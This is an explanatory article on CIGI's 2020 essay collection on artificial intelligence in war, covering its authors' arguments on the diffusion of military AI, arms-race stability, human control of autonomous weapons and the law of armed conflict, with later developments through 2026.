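# Modern Conflict and Artificial Intelligence: the 2020 Essay Collection from the Centre for International Governance Innovation

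## The report, its authors and the questions it asked

*Modern Conflict and Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of seven short essays on artificial intelligence (AI) in war and international security, with some attention to disinformation and the regulation of civilian AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published it in November 2020. Meg King, who directed the Science and Technology Innovation Program at the Wilson Center in Washington, and Aaron Shull, CIGI's managing director and general counsel, wrote the introduction. They intended the collection for policy makers, and most of the essays end with advice to governments.

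Jim Balsillie founded CIGI in 2001, when he was co-chief executive of Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. The federal government promised $30 million to match his contribution, according to Investment Executive's *Canada pledges $30 million to governance centre*, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives 30 January 2003 as the start of the grant. The centre first studied the stability of international finance and later took up data, online platforms and AI. Global Affairs Canada's *Departmental Sustainable Development Strategy*, which follows the federal strategy for 2016 to 2019, still lists CIGI under up-front multi-year funding. Ontario also paid about $3.2 million a year until 2019. CIGI then cut its annual budget from $12 million to $8 million and eliminated 32 jobs in two rounds. The smaller institute that produced the collection still had about $175 million in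 assets.

### Four questions and seven essays

King and Shull pose four questions in their *Introduction*. Is existing international law adequate? Will AI change the traditional structures of state power? Will it make international relations more or less stable? How will governments and private companies work with each other, and what will follow from their choices? The essays overlap a good deal, but each emphasizes one of these questions.

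Liis Vihul wrote the main contribution on law, *International Legal Regulation of Autonomous Technologies*. In 2020 she headed Cyber Law International, a firm that trains and advises governments. She had spent nine years as an analyst at NATO's cyber defence centre and was advising Estonia's foreign ministry in United Nations talks on information security. She argues that much existing law applies to autonomous technology in war, and that no single treaty on autonomy is likely soon.

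In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Michael C. Horowitz writes about state power. He was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and director of Perry World House, its global affairs centre, and had earlier worked in the policy office of the US Department of Defense. Horowitz expects most military uses of AI to spread quickly. That would limit the first-mover advantage, because those who develop or adopt a technology first keep their lead only until others can copy it. He thinks the greater danger for a leading military is failing to reorganise itself around the new tools.

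Two authors are more worried about stability. *A New Arms Race and Global Stability* is by Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament who was then directing a project on digital health and AI at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. He had chaired the international expert group on autonomous weapons, which agreed on a set of guiding principles in 2018. He fears that rivals who cannot see into each other's algorithms will assume the worst. *Artificial Intelligence and Keeping Humans “in the Loop”* is by Robert Mazzolin, a retired Canadian brigadier-general who was then chief cybersecurity strategist at the RHEA Group, an engineering and security company. His last military post was vice director of strategic plans and policy at US Cyber Command. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's action, or who monitors it and can intervene. Mazzolin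 asks whether armed forces will keep one there once doing so slows them down in a fight.

The other three essays are about companies as much as states. In *Public and Private Dimensions of AI Technology and Security*, Maya Medeiros wants regulators and firms to work out rules together. She was an intellectual property lawyer and a partner at Norton Rose Fulbright Canada, with a degree in mathematics and computer science. In *Influence Operations and Disinformation on Social Media*, Samantha Bradshaw blames the design of the platforms for much of the reach of state propaganda. She had worked at CIGI before joining the Computational Propaganda Project at Oxford, according to *Samantha Bradshaw*, a 2017–18 contributor's note in the Journal of International Affairs. Daniel Araya, a consultant on technology policy, and Rodrigo Nieto-Gómez wrote the opening essay, *Renewing Multilateral Governance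 in the Age of AI*. In King and Shull's summary, Araya and Nieto-Gómez argue that AI is an ingredient in other products, and that regulators will get further with good design norms than with a regime like the one for nuclear non-proliferation.

### The terms

Most of the authors treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across many sectors. Electricity and the steam engine are the usual precedents. Horowitz distinguishes general-purpose technologies from purely military ones, such as stealth, and from "dual-use" ones, such as satellite positioning, which soldiers and civilians both use but which have a fairly specific function. AI covers everything from film recommendations to software that looks for missile launches. The classification matters because a technology with so many civilian developers and buyers is hard to keep secret. It is also hard to regulate, because,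 as Horowitz points out, a binding agreement becomes more difficult as AI matters to more actors.

The recent progress comes from machine learning, in which a system learns from examples and data without a programmer writing out every rule. Nearly everything in the collection concerns narrow AI, which does one task or a small range of tasks. Horowitz's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do a broad range of cognitive tasks as well as people or better. King and Shull saw little evidence that narrow systems would rapidly turn into AGI, and they set it aside as a case for which governments would have to start again.

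An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats often call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system". A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. In practice, this difference can easily disappear, because an officer who approves whatever the software proposes makes the decision only formally. Horowitz expected most military AI to be used outside targeting, in areas such as logistics and personnel.

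International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, applies to all of this in wartime. Its central duty is distinction, which requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. A second duty, proportionality, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Vihul adds that a state answers for how its forces use their weapons, while an individual can be prosecuted for a war crime, which generally requires intent and knowledge. Autonomous weapons complicate individual responsibility more obviously than state responsibility, since the person who switched the weapon on may not have known what it would hit.

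States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Gill chaired the CCW's expert group on the subject, and he and Vihul both draw on its reports.

### The Canadian setting in 2020

Canada's defence policy in 2020 was *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, which the Department of National Defence had issued in 2017. The title refers to a country strong at home, secure in North America alongside the United States, and engaged in the world. King and Shull base their description of the threat on the policy's passage about hybrid methods, which they quote. These methods combine diplomatic, informational, cyber, military and economic instruments in a coordinated way, often in a "grey zone" below the threshold of armed conflict. They rely on misinformation and deniability, and they make it easier for one state to misread another. King and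 Shull expect AI to make the problem worse. Bradshaw cites the same policy when she classes social media campaigns as hybrid methods. Examples from 2020 include Russian and Chinese accounts spreading conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

In the introduction, King and Shull also state a more partisan aim, writing that the essays offer a blueprint for, among other things, "preserving North American technological leadership" in near-term uses of AI. This fits poorly with the essays. Horowitz doubts that anyone can hold a lead for long in most applications. Gill addresses the nuclear-armed states and the international community at large, and Vihul expects the European Union to be the first to write far-reaching binding rules. Although the collection's framing is Canadian, Canada hardly figures in its arguments. Gill and Vihul do not mention it, Horowitz names it once in a list of governments raising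 their spending on AI, and Medeiros gives it one sentence, on the national cyber security strategy and a commitment to work with France on ethical AI.

Other Canadians were writing about military AI that autumn. Project Ploughshares, a peace research organisation, published *How should militaries use AI?* (2020) in its magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor. Erin Yantzi, a research intern, based the article mostly on the views of outside experts, so it is better evidence of the organisation's concerns than of a worked-out position. Yantzi grants that some talk of an AI revolution in warfare is exaggerated. The worries she collects are close to those of Gill and Mazzolin. The political scientist Jennifer Spindel wants "circuit breakers" to limit the consequences of very fast military action. Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center fears blind trust in systems that nobody understands, and an arms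 race in which each side sees a reason to deploy first. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, warns that haste will lead developers to cut corners on testing. He recommends teams of people and machines to keep meaningful human control, the standard that people retain enough understanding of and influence over a use of force to be responsible for it.

The two publications differ on the remedy. Yantzi covers the campaign for a ban, including an open letter signed by about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 165 non-governmental organisations. Gill notes the proposals for a complete ban, but he recommends that states agree on national reviews of autonomous weapons and exclude any that cannot comply with the law. Shull and two CIGI colleagues took part in the workshop behind *AI, Global Governance and International Public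 Policy* (2021), as did Branka Marijan and Jessica West of Project Ploughshares.

### What CIGI did next, and who took notice

Within a year CIGI was working directly with the armed forces. In the autumn of 2021 and winter of 2022 it ran a series of online workshops with Defence Research and Development Canada, the research agency of the Department of National Defence. The agency initiated the series and paid for the resulting report with a grant. The workshops covered semi-autonomous systems, cybersecurity and "pan-domain command and control", which means linking sensors and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Their stated purpose was to inform the agency's research programmes and contribute to an AI strategy for the department and the forces.

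Araya (2022), by then a senior fellow at CIGI, summarised the discussions in *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security*. The 2020 essays were mostly about how to govern military AI, whereas the workshops focused on what Canada needed in order to adopt it, with ethics and bias as conditions to meet, as one would expect when a defence agency sets the agenda. Araya also reported figures from a study by the Global Advantage Consulting Group that bear on the hope of technological leadership. Of 543 AI firms in Canada, 47 already worked on defence and security and another 54 had products that might be used there. Canada ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2021 but only fifteenth for patents, and 187 Canadian AI companies had closed permanently or passed to foreign owners since 2018.

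In March 2022 CIGI published Araya and King's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security*. They again start from Canadian defence policy and from AI as a general-purpose technology, but they use the term to make a different point from Horowitz's. The paper's *Executive Summary* describes AI as a "force multiplier" that can go into many kinds of weapon, whereas a nuclear warhead has a single use. They see a role for Canada, as a middle power, in getting states to share information and discuss their capabilities and intentions.

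CIGI also published a second series of essays, which Momani, Shull and Bélanger introduced in *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*. Alex Wilner opened the series with an essay on deterrence, in which he returned to Mazzolin's problem that states more willing to remove people from decisions could gain a strategic advantage. Marijan of Project Ploughshares also contributed. More recently, in *AI at War*, Marie Lamensch described the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as laboratories for a new kind of warfare, "governed, for now, by no one". Her judgement is much bleaker than that of Vihul, who wrote in 2020 of a "dense international legal framework".

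Evidence that the 2020 collection influenced policy is thin. The clearest citation comes from within CIGI, where Araya and King cite the essay Araya wrote with Nieto-Gómez. The Social Science Research Council reposted two paragraphs of Vihul's essay, *International Legal Regulation of Autonomous Technologies*, as a news item. Perry World House publicised its own director's contribution to what it called a "new essay series", in a post that PennNETS (2020), another University of Pennsylvania account, shared on 24 November 2020. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security*, Wright's (2023) summary of CIGI's work on military AI for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, covers the 2022 paper, not the 2020 collection.

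The defence agency's grant shows that officials thought CIGI a suitable host for the discussion, but not that they had adopted any argument from the essays. The authors' careers are no better as evidence of the essays' influence, since Gill had chaired the expert group and Mazzolin had held his commands before either wrote for CIGI. Bradshaw has since testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee about Russian interference, as an assistant professor at American University, but she said her testimony was based on eight years of research.

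## AI, the balance of power and the risk of an arms race

Two essays in the collection deal directly with military power. Horowitz asks which countries AI will make stronger, and Gill asks whether countries can compete over AI without drifting into a war that none of them wants.

### Why AI should spread quickly

Horowitz classifies AI as a general-purpose technology. Companies and universities worldwide work on it, and others can learn from what they publish and sell. Purely military technologies such as stealth attract less investment, and their developers keep their work secret. Horowitz's earlier research on military innovation found that technologies with commercial roots generally spread faster than those with military ones. AI's recent progress has come from industry and universities, although DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund the field's early research. He therefore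 expects any country with a substantial military and an information economy to copy most AI advances fairly soon.

Shortages of people and computing power could slow the copying. Skilled programmers were scarce in 2020, but he expected the shortage to ease as universities trained more. Training a leading model took massive computing power, but he thought its relative cost was falling. Rivals also learn something just from seeing that a new algorithm works, and spies can steal the rest. If so, most first-mover advantages will be small. His example is Project Maven, an American programme that adapted commercial image recognition to drone video. US forces used its software in the 2026 war on Iran.

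He makes an exception for software that helps commanders manage a large battle on several fronts at once. Few businesses need anything like it, so armed forces would have to pay for the research themselves and would keep the results secret. The first country to develop it could hold its lead for some time. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) had left open whether military AI would grow out of commercial products and spread widely, or whether the important uses would be purely military and only the great powers could compete. By 2020 he leaned towards the commercial future for most uses.

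The exception may be smaller than he supposed. In *AI in military decision-making*, a chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, Garcia writes that private technology companies now create most military AI, which armed forces then adapt. If this is also true of battle management, rivals can buy or copy much of the underlying software, but not the classified data or the connections to sensors and weapons.

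### The price of keeping up

The claim about computing power has held up only in part. Horowitz cited two sources for it. One, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that the computation needed to match a famous image classifier from 2012 had fallen steeply. The other was an article in The Economist headlined "The cost of training machines is becoming a problem". The two are compatible because reaching a level that somebody else has already reached gets cheaper every year, while setting a new record gets more expensive.

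Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. These are prices for using a model, and Horowitz was writing about training one, but most armed forces will only ever be users. By contrast, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Competition for top researchers has not eased much either. Press reports in 2025 put some of Meta's offers above $100 million.

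The United States has also deliberately raised the barrier by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has rewritten the rules more than once. Some chips still get past the controls. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were probably moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Even under the controls, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models trail the leading American systems by only some months.

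A few months is a short lead by military standards, since armed forces usually need years to buy something and learn to use it. So Horowitz was right about how quickly others could follow. But only a handful of companies can afford to lead, nearly all of them American or Chinese. He warned of this possibility in the 2018 article, saying that high computing costs could help "the rich get richer".

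### Aircraft carriers and drone swarms

Access to a technology does little for an armed force until it works out how to fight with it. Horowitz thinks this step matters more for the balance of power than who invents the technology, and his main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier with HMS Furious in 1918. Because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it used the carrier's aircraft to spot for their guns. The American and Japanese navies needed to project power across the Pacific, and they saw the carrier as a mobile airfield. During the Second World War the United States reorganised its navy around the striking power of carrier aircraft, while the Royal Navy fell behind, held back by internal politics and its own history.

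Carrier warfare was hard to copy, even for countries that knew it was the right approach. As Horowitz points out in a 2018 article, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed. China's navy had worked at it for twenty years and was only beginning to be competent.

In Horowitz's view, the United States is now in the position Britain was in. Some uses of AI would hardly disturb it, because software that detects missile launches or helps people identify targets only does a familiar job better. Swarms of cheap drones, with one pilot overseeing many aircraft, would disrupt it more. The air force is organised around small numbers of very expensive F-35 fighters and their highly trained pilots, who also tend to run it. The 2018 article gives an example from the US Navy, which had a demonstrator, the X-47B, that could take off from a carrier and land on it autonomously. The navy chose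 to spend its money instead on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35, which looks a lot like using carriers to spot for battleships.

The war in Ukraine offers some support for this argument. Ukraine had few modern aircraft and no powerful lobby of fighter pilots, and in 2024 it set up a separate military branch for uncrewed systems. But people still pilot most of its drones, so the drones are better evidence for the value of large numbers of cheap weapons than for the value of AI swarms.

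### Why leaders might keep their lead

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, think electricity is a better precedent for AI than the aircraft carrier. The carrier is a single innovation that a navy either manages to adopt or doesn't, whereas electricity changed searchlights, telephones, gunfire control, transport and weapons factories over several decades. They call such a change a "general-purpose military transformation". To get the full benefit, an army needs more than a dynamo. It needs electricians, suppliers and power systems from the civilian economy, and a country without these cannot make up for the lack within its armed forces. Ding and Dafoe therefore reject Horowitz's prediction that commercially driven AI would narrow the gaps between militaries. If the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industry behind them, AI will reinforce their lead.

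The evidence comes mainly from Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military was keen on electricity. It sponsored research, trained scientists and jammed Japanese radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when war cut off imports of transformers and measuring instruments, its industry could not replace them. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to its marching orders. Germany took about 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle. Britain, with a far larger electrical industry, had effective wireless communications, and its engineers tracked German submarines by their signals.

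Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so general backwardness could explain all this. Ding and Dafoe try to rule that out by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same years but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. The comparison is clever, but it is a single case, as they acknowledge, and a poor country might do better at submarines simply because a fleet needs much less from the rest of the economy.

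They and Horowitz disagree about what holds armed forces back. The United States has the most to lose if the obstacle is habit and internal politics, but the most to gain if it is a shortage of engineers and suppliers, provided that its companies are willing to work with the military. DeepMind, for one, was refusing to do so in 2018. Both obstacles are real, and although the American armed forces can draw on a superb AI industry, they also have to persuade a great many fighter pilots to accept the technology.

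Ding and Dafoe also expect a long gestation period, which could last until around the 2050s if it began with the machine learning advances of the early 2010s and follows the pace of electricity. AI has improved far faster than the dynamo did, so that date now looks late, but adoption has been slower than invention. Activists told the Associated Press (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale.

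### Rivals who cannot see each other's software

Quick diffusion of AI advances would not prevent an arms race. Horowitz argues in his 2018 article that if advances are hard to copy, states will fear being left behind, and if they are easy to copy, states will have to keep advancing just to maintain their position. Gill considers how this competition affects stability, a term arms control experts use in several senses.

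His first worry is that machines could lower the threshold for using force. A government that can send them instead of soldiers no longer has to fear the "body bags" and may fight over things it would otherwise have let pass. The other risks are to three kinds of stability between armed rivals. Arms race stability exists when neither side feels it must build more weapons because the other might. Crisis stability exists when neither side has a strong reason to shoot first in a tense confrontation. Autonomous systems could weaken crisis stability by misjudging a situation or escalating before anyone intervenes. Deterrence stability depends on each nuclear power's confidence that it could strike back after an attack, so that nobody gains by starting one.

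Nuclear powers usually rely on submarines to ensure that they could retaliate after an attack. During the Cold War the superpowers agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. They also put missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not find and so could not destroy. Gill suggests that AI could make it easier to follow these submarines as they leave port for their patrol areas. An adversary able to follow them all could hope to destroy them at the start of a war. Their owner might launch early or put more weapons on alert if it feared this, even if the adversary had no such ability. Gill offers no evidence that anyone can do this yet, and because software can only interpret what sensors pick up, the danger depends as much on equipment such as seabed microphones as on algorithms.

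He also suggests that a state losing ground to a stronger opponent might rush immature AI into its most destructive weapons to frighten that opponent back into negotiations. He cites the discussion of Poseidon, Russia's autonomous nuclear torpedo. Or, if one nuclear power used AI to gain an advantage in conventional fighting, another might threaten to use nuclear weapons sooner.

These risks grow when rivals cannot measure each other's strength. Gill points out that nuclear tests and missile launches were visible from outside, whereas algorithms and training data are not. Each side therefore has to guess, and probably overestimates the other's military AI. Horowitz's 2018 article gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone with a remote human pilot. A version flown by an algorithm would look exactly the same from the outside, so rivals could not tell the two apart in satellite photographs.

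States that are uncertain about a rival's strength tend to overestimate it, because overestimating wastes money while underestimating may lose a war. In the late 1950s, Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which satellite photographs helped to disprove. Garcia reports the same habit today, with states keeping their military AI secret and others assuming the worst in response.

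The situation is better than Gill feared in one respect, because the commercial models on which much military software now depends are on public sale, and anyone in Beijing or Washington can test them. Unreleased models remain hidden, as does the way armed forces use the released ones. In 2020 Gill thought that the extent of the race was hard to discern and that much of the contest was still commercial. He expected digital technology to be just one of many influences on the balance of power. His guess that deployment would come earlier at sea has proved less accurate, since the best-known uses have been against targets on land.

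### What became of Gill's proposals

Gill wanted states to discuss autonomous weapons in their existing talks on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. He hoped they would explain their intentions and share examples of good and bad practice, as nuclear powers had done about the safety of their arsenals.

Autonomous weapons are on more agendas now. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on them in 2023, and most governments have backed such a text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Agreement among the main military powers has been harder to reach. The Associated Press reported that a CCW review conference in November 2026 decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who made Gill his technology envoy in 2022, had wanted a treaty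 by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban and the United States was among those opposed, according to a Swiss news report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless called the new mandate a significant step forward.

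The talks in which nuclear powers might have discussed the subject have mostly collapsed. Mely Caballero-Anthony of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described the collapse in *A World Rearmed* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The conference that reviews the nuclear non-proliferation treaty then ended without agreement for the third time running. Gill's proposal needed such structures, which he had already complained in 2020 were "withering away".

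He also asked the nuclear-armed states to reach political understandings that would keep AI decision-support systems separate from strategic weapons. Even without them, he had some hope of restraint, because the people who run nuclear forces prefer hardwired systems whose failure rates they can calculate. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a step in this direction by affirming that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this covers only the final decision. An AI system could still sort the satellite data, report that missiles are on the way and suggest a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide would have little other information. Garcia thinks AI in early warning, intelligence and missile defence could lead to this kind of miscalculation, and describes confidence-building measures between states as underdeveloped.

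### Does China's data give it an advantage?

Mazzolin and Horowitz disagree about China. Mazzolin writes that its central planning, its "socialist market economy" and the vast amount of data its population produces could give it an advantage. Horowitz doubts this. He argues that data about shoppers and commuters helps a government watch its citizens or predict what consumers will buy, though even for these purposes each additional batch is less useful than the last. Such data will not help train a computer to supply an army. He thinks data from the American military's decades of war is more useful for that, and that simulations can fill some of the gaps.

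Developments since 2020 mostly support Horowitz's view. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from three American companies, and Chinese developers are behind despite China's larger population. Chip controls also hold China back, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of data. But if a large population's data were decisive, one would expect to see the effect by now. Neither author foresaw how far developers would get with text and computer code, much of it from the open internet, where China has no special advantage. Horowitz's confidence in American war data also seems a little less justified now, because the most relevant records for drone warfare belong to Ukraine and Russia.

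### How near is general intelligence?

King and Shull doubted that narrow systems would soon become AGI. They cited an MIT Technology Review article about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion parameters but still showed a "poor grasp of reality". Mazzolin thought AI with human-level cognition or better could be "a relatively near-term prospect". This stretched the meaning of "near-term", since he cited predictions from 2011 of an explosion in capabilities by 2045.

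Mazzolin was closer to the truth, because GPT-3's mistakes were a poor guide to what its successors would do. As of late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on how uneven an AGI's abilities can be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes systems that can write software, analyse scientific material and help to plan operations, but whose performance still varies with the context. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than random guessing.

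Horowitz's conclusion covers only narrow AI. It depends on followers being able to copy an advance before the leader has moved far ahead. That might not hold for a general system that could write other algorithms, work in many domains and learn new things without forgetting old ones. Its owner could use it to build the next system, and would improve at logistics, weapons design and code-breaking at once, while a rival was still copying the previous version. Horowitz wrote in 2020 that this would give the first mover a substantial advantage. In 2018 he had thought it unlikely that one country could get so far ahead before others caught up.

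So far, events fit the 2018 view better. Two companies refuted the same hypothesis within weeks of each other, and Chinese models are only months behind. But a lead of a few months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting unseen code about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

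## Human control of autonomous weapons and the law of war

Mazzolin's phrase "in the loop" covers both a person who must approve each attack and one who only watches and can stop it. If that person does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that is only supervised shoots. Nobody watches a fully autonomous weapon after activation, although somebody still chose to switch it on in a particular place.

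### The case for taking people out

Mazzolin, following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, thinks AI weapons might behave better than soldiers in the same situation because machines do not get exhausted, frightened or angry. Soldiers in these states misjudge what they see and kill people they should not. The argument deals with only one cause of unlawful killing, however. Soldiers also kill civilians because somebody orders them to, and a soldier can refuse such an order.

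The same lack of fear could make wars easier to start, and wars could last longer because machines do not tire. Prosecutors would find it harder to say who was to blame for a war crime. Terrorists might also get the weapons, and police might then want them too.

Mazzolin's last objection is that an enemy can manipulate the system. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which the system learns. An "adversarial example" is an input altered to fool a system that has already been trained. Gill cites a 3D-printed turtle that Google's image recognition mistook for a gun. Mazzolin thinks a human overseer may be a necessary safeguard as long as AI cannot detect such manipulation by itself. But the overseer would have to check what the system has identified, and somebody supervising fifty drones may not have time.

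### Twenty seconds

Mazzolin's main worry is speed. A weapon that has to wait for human approval is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to stop requiring it.

In a hypothetical attack, a missile flying at 900 metres per second appears on a ship's radar 18 kilometres away, which leaves 20 seconds before impact. The officer on duty needs 15 seconds to approve a shot, and the interception takes another 8, so approval comes three seconds too late. If the officer only has the power to veto, the ship can fire at once.

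But the veto gives the officer little control. The interceptor reaches the missile after 8 seconds, too soon for an officer who needs 15 to decide. Even if the ship delays its shot until the last possible moment, the officer gets only 12 seconds. This may be acceptable in missile defence, where the dilemma is at its worst but human judgement also adds least, since few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 900 metres per second. It would be much less acceptable for a weapon targeting people in a town, where mistakes are far more likely and waiting a few more seconds often does little harm.

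Jamming is another reason for autonomy, because an operator cannot approve or veto a strike by a drone that has lost its radio link. Mazzolin does not discuss this reason, but it has been important in Ukraine.

Gill proposes that states agree to slow down. He calls this the "gift of time", after Jonathan Schell's 1998 book on abolishing nuclear weapons. Alongside the national weapons reviews he recommends, states would compare their experience of how well operators and machines work together. They could then identify and avoid situations in which the fighting moves too fast for people to supervise the system or understand its output.

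Part of this is already law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, requires its parties to review new weapons. But they review their own weapons, mostly in secret, and Gill offers no way for others to check the results. A defender also cannot always take more time, as in the missile example, where the attacker sets the pace. An agreement of this kind would work best for attacks that a state can choose to make slowly, if its forces still kept to the agreement when they were losing.

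### Was there an American pledge?

Mazzolin warns that competition with China and Russia may push the United States to abandon its "current pledge to keep humans in the loop". He gives no source for the pledge, and it does not appear in the policy then in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. That policy required designs that allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, without approving each shot.

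American diplomats have defended this position in Geneva. In 2018 they told the CCW's expert group that the focus on "meaningful human control" was "misplaced", as West (2024) recounts in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. An operator can fully control a weapon and still use bad judgement, and the diplomats thought the right amount of human involvement depended on the weapon and the situation.

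The 2012 directive even exempted weapons like the one on the invented ship from its special review. Without that review, an autonomous weapon under human supervision could defend a base or a crewed vessel against rapid or overwhelming attacks, provided it did not select people as targets. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The directive came closest to a pledge in its rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft were not to attack targets an operator had not already selected if the craft lost contact.

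The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version but kept the sentence on human judgement. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, commented that changing the sentence would have been very significant, while Human Rights Watch (2023) regretted that the department had not cleared up the ambiguity. The exemption for supervised defence now also covers the protection of uncrewed vehicles. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, but only for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

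Mazzolin was more accurate about the pressure than about the pledge. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a push to put AI into weapons without agreement on what an "autonomous weapon" is. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth top-level command running American operations, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the project (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

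### What the existing law requires

Vihul argues from existing law. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, but the CCW's expert group has confirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including these. Armed forces must therefore be able to assess the harm that a weapon is likely to do to civilians. If they use a weapon without being able to assess that harm reliably enough, they are using it indiscriminately, and their state has broken the law. Whether anyone is guilty of a war crime is a separate question that depends on intent and knowledge.

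If an army releases a drone over a town without knowing how often it mistakes buses for troop carriers, and the drone destroys a bus, Vihul's reasoning would put the state in breach, arguably from the moment of launch. The officer who launched the drone neither meant to hit a bus nor knew that it would. The launch may have been reckless, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires at least an awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

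Vihul does not say how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, though the standard matters a great deal in practice. A weapon that misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand might be more accurate than a tired gunner and still kill many civilians if an army uses it often.

She cites the Rome Statute's list of war crimes as Article "8(b)(2)", but it is in Article 8(2)(b). She also cites Article 51(4)(a) of Additional Protocol I for indiscriminate use, but that provision covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. An army may aim at a real military target and still be unable to predict what else the weapon will destroy. Article 51(4)(c), on weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, fits that case better, as does the duty in Article 57 to take precautions. Her argument still holds with both corrections. A bigger difficulty is that the United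 States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol or joined the International Criminal Court. The protocol's core rules still bind them as customary law, but they have more room to argue about the details.

### Who answers for a mistake

West, a Canadian law professor and former armoured officer, thinks the worry about an "accountability gap" is overblown. The Department of National Defence helped pay for her paper. She replies first to critics who say that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. In a battle at sea or in the air, there may be no civilians to confuse with the enemy. Elsewhere, the law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and programmers could build this presumption into the software. They could also prevent a system from attacking any child, even one who had become a lawful target by fighting.

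Under her test, a commander may not use a system that is worse than the available people at telling targets from civilians or estimating the harm. If the system is better, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to use it where feasible.

When something goes wrong with an autonomous weapon, West would first ask whether the commander understood it and deployed it lawfully. Commanders must also prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A programmer or operator who acted negligently can face consequences. Sometimes the cause will be a software error that nobody could have foreseen, and then perhaps no one is guilty of a crime. The state must still stop using the weapon in that way and pay reparations, because the acts of its armed forces count as its own.

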